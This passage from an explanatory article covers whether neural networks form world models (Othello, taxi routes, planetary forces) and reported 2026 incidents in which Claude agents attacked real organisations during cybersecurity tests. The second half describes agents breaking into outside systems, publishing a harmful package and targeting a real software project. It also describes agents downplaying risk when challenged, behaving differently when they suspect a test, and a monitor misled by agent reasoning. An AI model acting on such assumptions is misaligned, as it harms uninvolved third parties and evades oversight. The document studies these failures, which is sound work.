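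4. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

In 1,000 positions from legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from examples, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from its record of the board.

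Vafa and colleagues later applied their own tests to Othello-GPT and to a version trained on championship games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The 2022 finding holds up well for the network trained on random games. The championship network failed even though Li and colleagues' best probe had classified about 90% of its squares correctly. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks learn more of the structure from random data than from real data. But the random set also had about 180 times as many games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

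### Planets without gravity

A network can use a board to choose moves without using it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training networks on a new task and watching how they generalised. In the town with four junctions, someone could give each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on a few routes, each labelled according to the junction where it ends. A network that relies on junctions should then give the same label to all new routes that end at the same junction.

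With Othello boards in place of junctions, a transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same label to move sequences that led to the same board, whether or not it had first trained on 20 million games. Its score for giving different labels to different boards was 0.62 with the earlier training and 0.84 without it. The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real board, so it had recovered enough of the board for its original task.

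Their main experiment used planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

> F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. Its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues next ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the predicted strength of the force. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. The same procedure recovered Newton's law each time from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

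Symbolic regression returns a formula even for noise, so the five formulas shouldn't be read as laws that the network had adopted. But a network that had learned Newton's law should have given similar results on every sample. Training on a simpler set, with only two bodies in each system, didn't produce Newton's law either. It led to F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which does weaken with distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues reply in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the training setup caused the failure. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. These started out unrelated, so the network had to learn that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. In the released network, the best linear prediction from its representations of the tokens explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, which makes it hard to calculate distances,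 let alone forces. In a smaller test, using ten times as many distinct tokens required about 14 times as much data to reach the same quality.

They made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, trained it on slightly noisy histories so that its errors didn't build up, and limited it to a few recent positions. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, but with a short one it developed internal representations of force. A short history suits Newton's law because the last two positions are enough to determine the next over a small time step.

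This is good evidence that the 2025 failure isn't a general limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues used an easier problem, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength, so the network never had to learn the effect of mass. Limiting the history also builds in part of Newton's physics. And finding representations of force inside the network doesn't by itself show that it would extrapolate correctly on a new task.

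### Tests on large language models

The 2024 study also tested eight large language models on a puzzle about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Bob is in seat 2 and Cat is in seat 3" imply the same seating arrangement, so a consistent model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 0.53, although the study's text says no model exceeded 40%.

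This test is also strict, since a single disagreement across five further statements counts as a failure. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score would mean that it gave consistent answers on about 73% of single statements. These models are now several generations old, so their 2024 scores are not a guide to current systems.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples, and they consider this much stronger evidence than earlier work provided. The result extends the 2022 finding to other models, but being able to read the board from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

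### Can many rules of thumb make a world model?

Researchers who studied the internal calculations of Othello-GPT concluded in 2024 that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, instead of a coherent model of the game. Another group reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in language models. Vafa and colleagues cite both to support their own results.

The contrast between rules and models is less sharp than this suggests. In the town with four junctions, two rules of thumb are enough to locate the taxi:

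- It is at the bottom if its last step was south, and otherwise at the top.
- It is on the right if its most recent step east or west was east, and otherwise on the left.

Together the two rules identify the junction after every possible ride, although neither mentions a junction or a street. A network that used them to look up the legal steps would therefore pass both tests perfectly. If a world model is anything that can be used to predict the dynamics, these rules are part of one. Zhu also defines the term broadly and doesn't require a model to capture every aspect of the environment.

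The test of a world model is therefore whether its rules agree with one another and cover the cases that arise. By that standard, the Othello-GPT trained on random games has a world model of legal play, whatever its internal calculations look like. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes don't have a world model of Manhattan, because their predictions for the same junction depend on how the taxi got there. The 2025 orbit network has a good model of where planets go but not of the forces on them.

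Critics of rules of thumb are right that the form of a model matters when the environment changes. Suppose the town opens a two-way street between A and B. A taxi that goes south and then east is now at B, but the first rule places it at the top because its last step wasn't south. The network will then locate the taxi at C and may output another step south, although no street runs south from B. Drawing in the new street is enough to correct a map, but correcting a collection of rules requires finding every rule that relied on the street not being there, and nobody has a list of the rules in a trained network.

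## What language-model agents assume about whether their surroundings are real

Unlike a network trained on taxi rides, a language-model agent writes out some of its reasoning before it acts, so an observer can look there for its assumptions, including whether it takes its surroundings to be real or part of a test. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed this largely to the models' false assumption that the real internet was part of a simulation.

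### What the prompt said and what was true

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's computers. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access enabled. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew about the error. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the data.

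Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had reached outside organisations.

| Model | What its recorded reasoning said | What it then did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The target was a real system | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Publishing a harmful software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Published the package, which 15 outside systems installed |
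| An internal research model | The targets were simulated; much later, that one was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 gave two reasons for its conclusion. It did not recognise the authorities that certified the identity of the websites it visited, although they were genuine, and the computers' date was in 2026. A model's training data end before anyone uses the model, so a correct date can look to the model like a future date.

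In two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the July account, Anthropic says the model continued in all four runs because of this assumption, but doesn't describe the model's reasoning on this point in the other two.

On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident from January and withdrew part of the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It had since tried several other ways to find out what they believed.

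### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

The simplest method is to interrupt a run and ask the model. Anthropic cut the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. This share fell while evidence that the internet was real accumulated. It was about 15% by the 250th action and close to zero around the 1,400th, when the model published the package.

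The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. The share that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question included a promise that the testers would not see the reply. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%, although it had received no new information. Overall, when challenged after acknowledging some chance of harm, it retracted the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

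Even a 1% chance of attacking a real company should have been enough to stop the agent. If failing the exercise is a loss of 1 unit and attacking a real company is a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from attacking is 10 units at a 1% chance and 50 units at a 5% chance. Both are larger than the 1 unit lost by failing the exercise, so an agent that weighs the outcomes this way should stop even if it thinks its surroundings are probably not real.

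Reading an agent's recorded reasoning avoids the influence that a question could have on its answer. To check how well the reasoning matched the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly done so in its reasoning for about 1%. For the internal research model, while it was testing whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% and 31%.

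Part of this gap may be justified. The copies had not read a prompt saying that everything was simulated. Security exercises often include realistic details, so an agent that knows it is in one should give such details less weight. But a working copy of much of the internet is much harder to fake than a single convincing web page. Mythos 5 should therefore have given the evidence more weight as it accumulated, yet it acknowledged the possibility of harm less and less.

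### Looking at internal activity

A third method is to look for the assumption in the network's activations, which Anthropic did with a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The tool sometimes invents content, so Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

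Research on open models uses simpler probes. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this work among other things, credits *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) with showing that linear probes can be used both to detect a model's awareness of being tested and to change it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies three measures to six models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters:

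1. A linear probe finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to being tested.
2. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judges whether the text shows awareness of a test.
3. Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model is writing, a ← a + αc, where the number α sets the strength of the push.

The third measure is needed because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, as with the Othello boards. If pushing along the direction changes how often a model mentions tests but not what it does, the direction may affect only the model's statements.

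A probe meant to distinguish tests from real use may also be detecting the kind of task, because real users and test designers tend to set different tasks. To address this, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, took tasks from its staff's real use of a coding assistant and ran them in its test environment. If a model can still distinguish the test from real use, the difference can't be due to the tasks.

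### Changing the evidence

In its most informative experiments, Anthropic changed the transcript instead of the activations. It replayed each model from a chosen point with altered evidence and counted how often the model continued.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays that carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | 67% |
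| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Further signs that the site was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A statement that the machine was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |

Whether the target company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, which depended on whether the model assumed it had permission to enter. When Anthropic asked, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission. But when Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

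The early version of Opus 4.6 in the January incident made a similar mistake. It never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but in 87% of that reasoning it treated the outside machines as part of the exercise. A search for the words "this is a test" would have found nothing in either model's reasoning.

Further signs that the site was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model carried on just as often. Anthropic suspects that momentum was part of the reason. A reminder that only the machines named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

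The internal research model acted on its written reasoning. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into that reasoning saying that the situation was real, the model stopped in every replay. It never stopped when the inserted sentence said that the internet was simulated. With no sentence inserted, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had originally recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic had presented the original stop as a hopeful sign about its newest model, but the replays suggest that it was partly luck.

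The methods can disagree even when none of them is faulty. Written reasoning may justify an action that the model would have taken anyway. Asking the model a question adds text that partly shapes its answer. Editing a transcript shows what the next action depends on, but all the earlier harmful steps remain in the transcript and may encourage another. If an implicit assumption is defined as one that behaviour depends on, editing is the most direct test for it. Anthropic nevertheless trusts reasoning and answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

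### When the model is right that it is in a test

A model that mistakes a real environment for a test can harm real people, and one that correctly recognises a test may behave differently there than in real use. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better than earlier models at knowing when it was being tested, which made it hard to tell whether the model was behaving well only because of the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a later Anthropic finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The rate was highest in some of the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown.

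Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This increase could mean that the model became better at recognising tests or just more inclined to mention them. Such counts also miss awareness that a model doesn't state, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

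A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in a real situation. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 30% of situations that seem real. It will misbehave in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of tests and up to 30% of real situations. Mythos 5 tended to do the opposite, treating a simulation as permission to misbehave. In Anthropic's simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated something as fake in its reasoning. Usually this was the whole environment, but in 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real and took the people for bots or actors.

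The newer models did severe harm only after calling the environment fake, so their rate of severe harm is the chance that they call it fake multiplied by the chance that they then do harm. A rate of 31% could come from a model that calls every simulation fake and does harm in 31% of them, or from one that calls half of them fake and does harm in 62% of those. If both mistook one real system in 20 for a fake, the first would do harm in 1.6% of real cases and the second in 3.1%. Anthropic reports that both chances are lower for the newer models than for Mythos 5. This is better evidence of improvement than the overall rate, though it still comes from a simulation.

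In July 2026, UK AISI ran one security challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access deliberately left on. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In one of these runs, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed that transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better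 because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation.

### More realistic tests, or plainer instructions

One response is to make tests harder to recognise, so that models' behaviour in them is a better guide to their behaviour elsewhere. UK AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. It reports that models consider whether they are being tested much less often there than in the standard version of the open-source tool it started from. Small clues can still reveal a test. In Anthropic's simulations, a language model writes the messages that supposedly come from humans, and Anthropic notes that they can read that way.

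Making both tests and training simulations realistic can lead a model to doubt that real situations are real. Suppose 99 of every 100 situations a model has met were simulated, and it now sees evidence 20 times as likely in a real place as in a simulated one. The probability that the place is real is then 20/(20 + 99), or only 17%. Anthropic suspects that training largely on simulations may bias its models in this way. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds, correct in these cases, that its surroundings were simulated.

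The other response is to tell agents where they are. The replays support this, since telling Mythos 5 plainly that a machine was live stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated one. But Kumari reports that in AISI's experiments the model often continued after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people uninvolved in the test, even when it acknowledged the harm. The two experiments started from different transcripts, and it is unclear which difference mattered. What agents are told also has to be true. The models in the July disclosure had been given specific but incorrect information about where they were.

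Telling a model that it is in a test also defeats the purpose of a realistic test. A test can stay realistic if the model is told which machines it may touch, because the same limit could also apply in real work. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents set such a limit. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not been clear that instructions about what was off limits "were necessary when using models with alignment training". Permission to give up may also help. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a task that a fault had made impossible, the model did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

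Developers will still want some tests without these instructions, because users forget to give them. Those tests need a sealed environment and someone to monitor them. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents at several companies and AISI was a lack of monitoring.

However, a monitor can adopt the agent's assumption that its surroundings aren't real. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, because with the internal research model, the monitor flagged only passages in which the agent had written about the harm it was doing.
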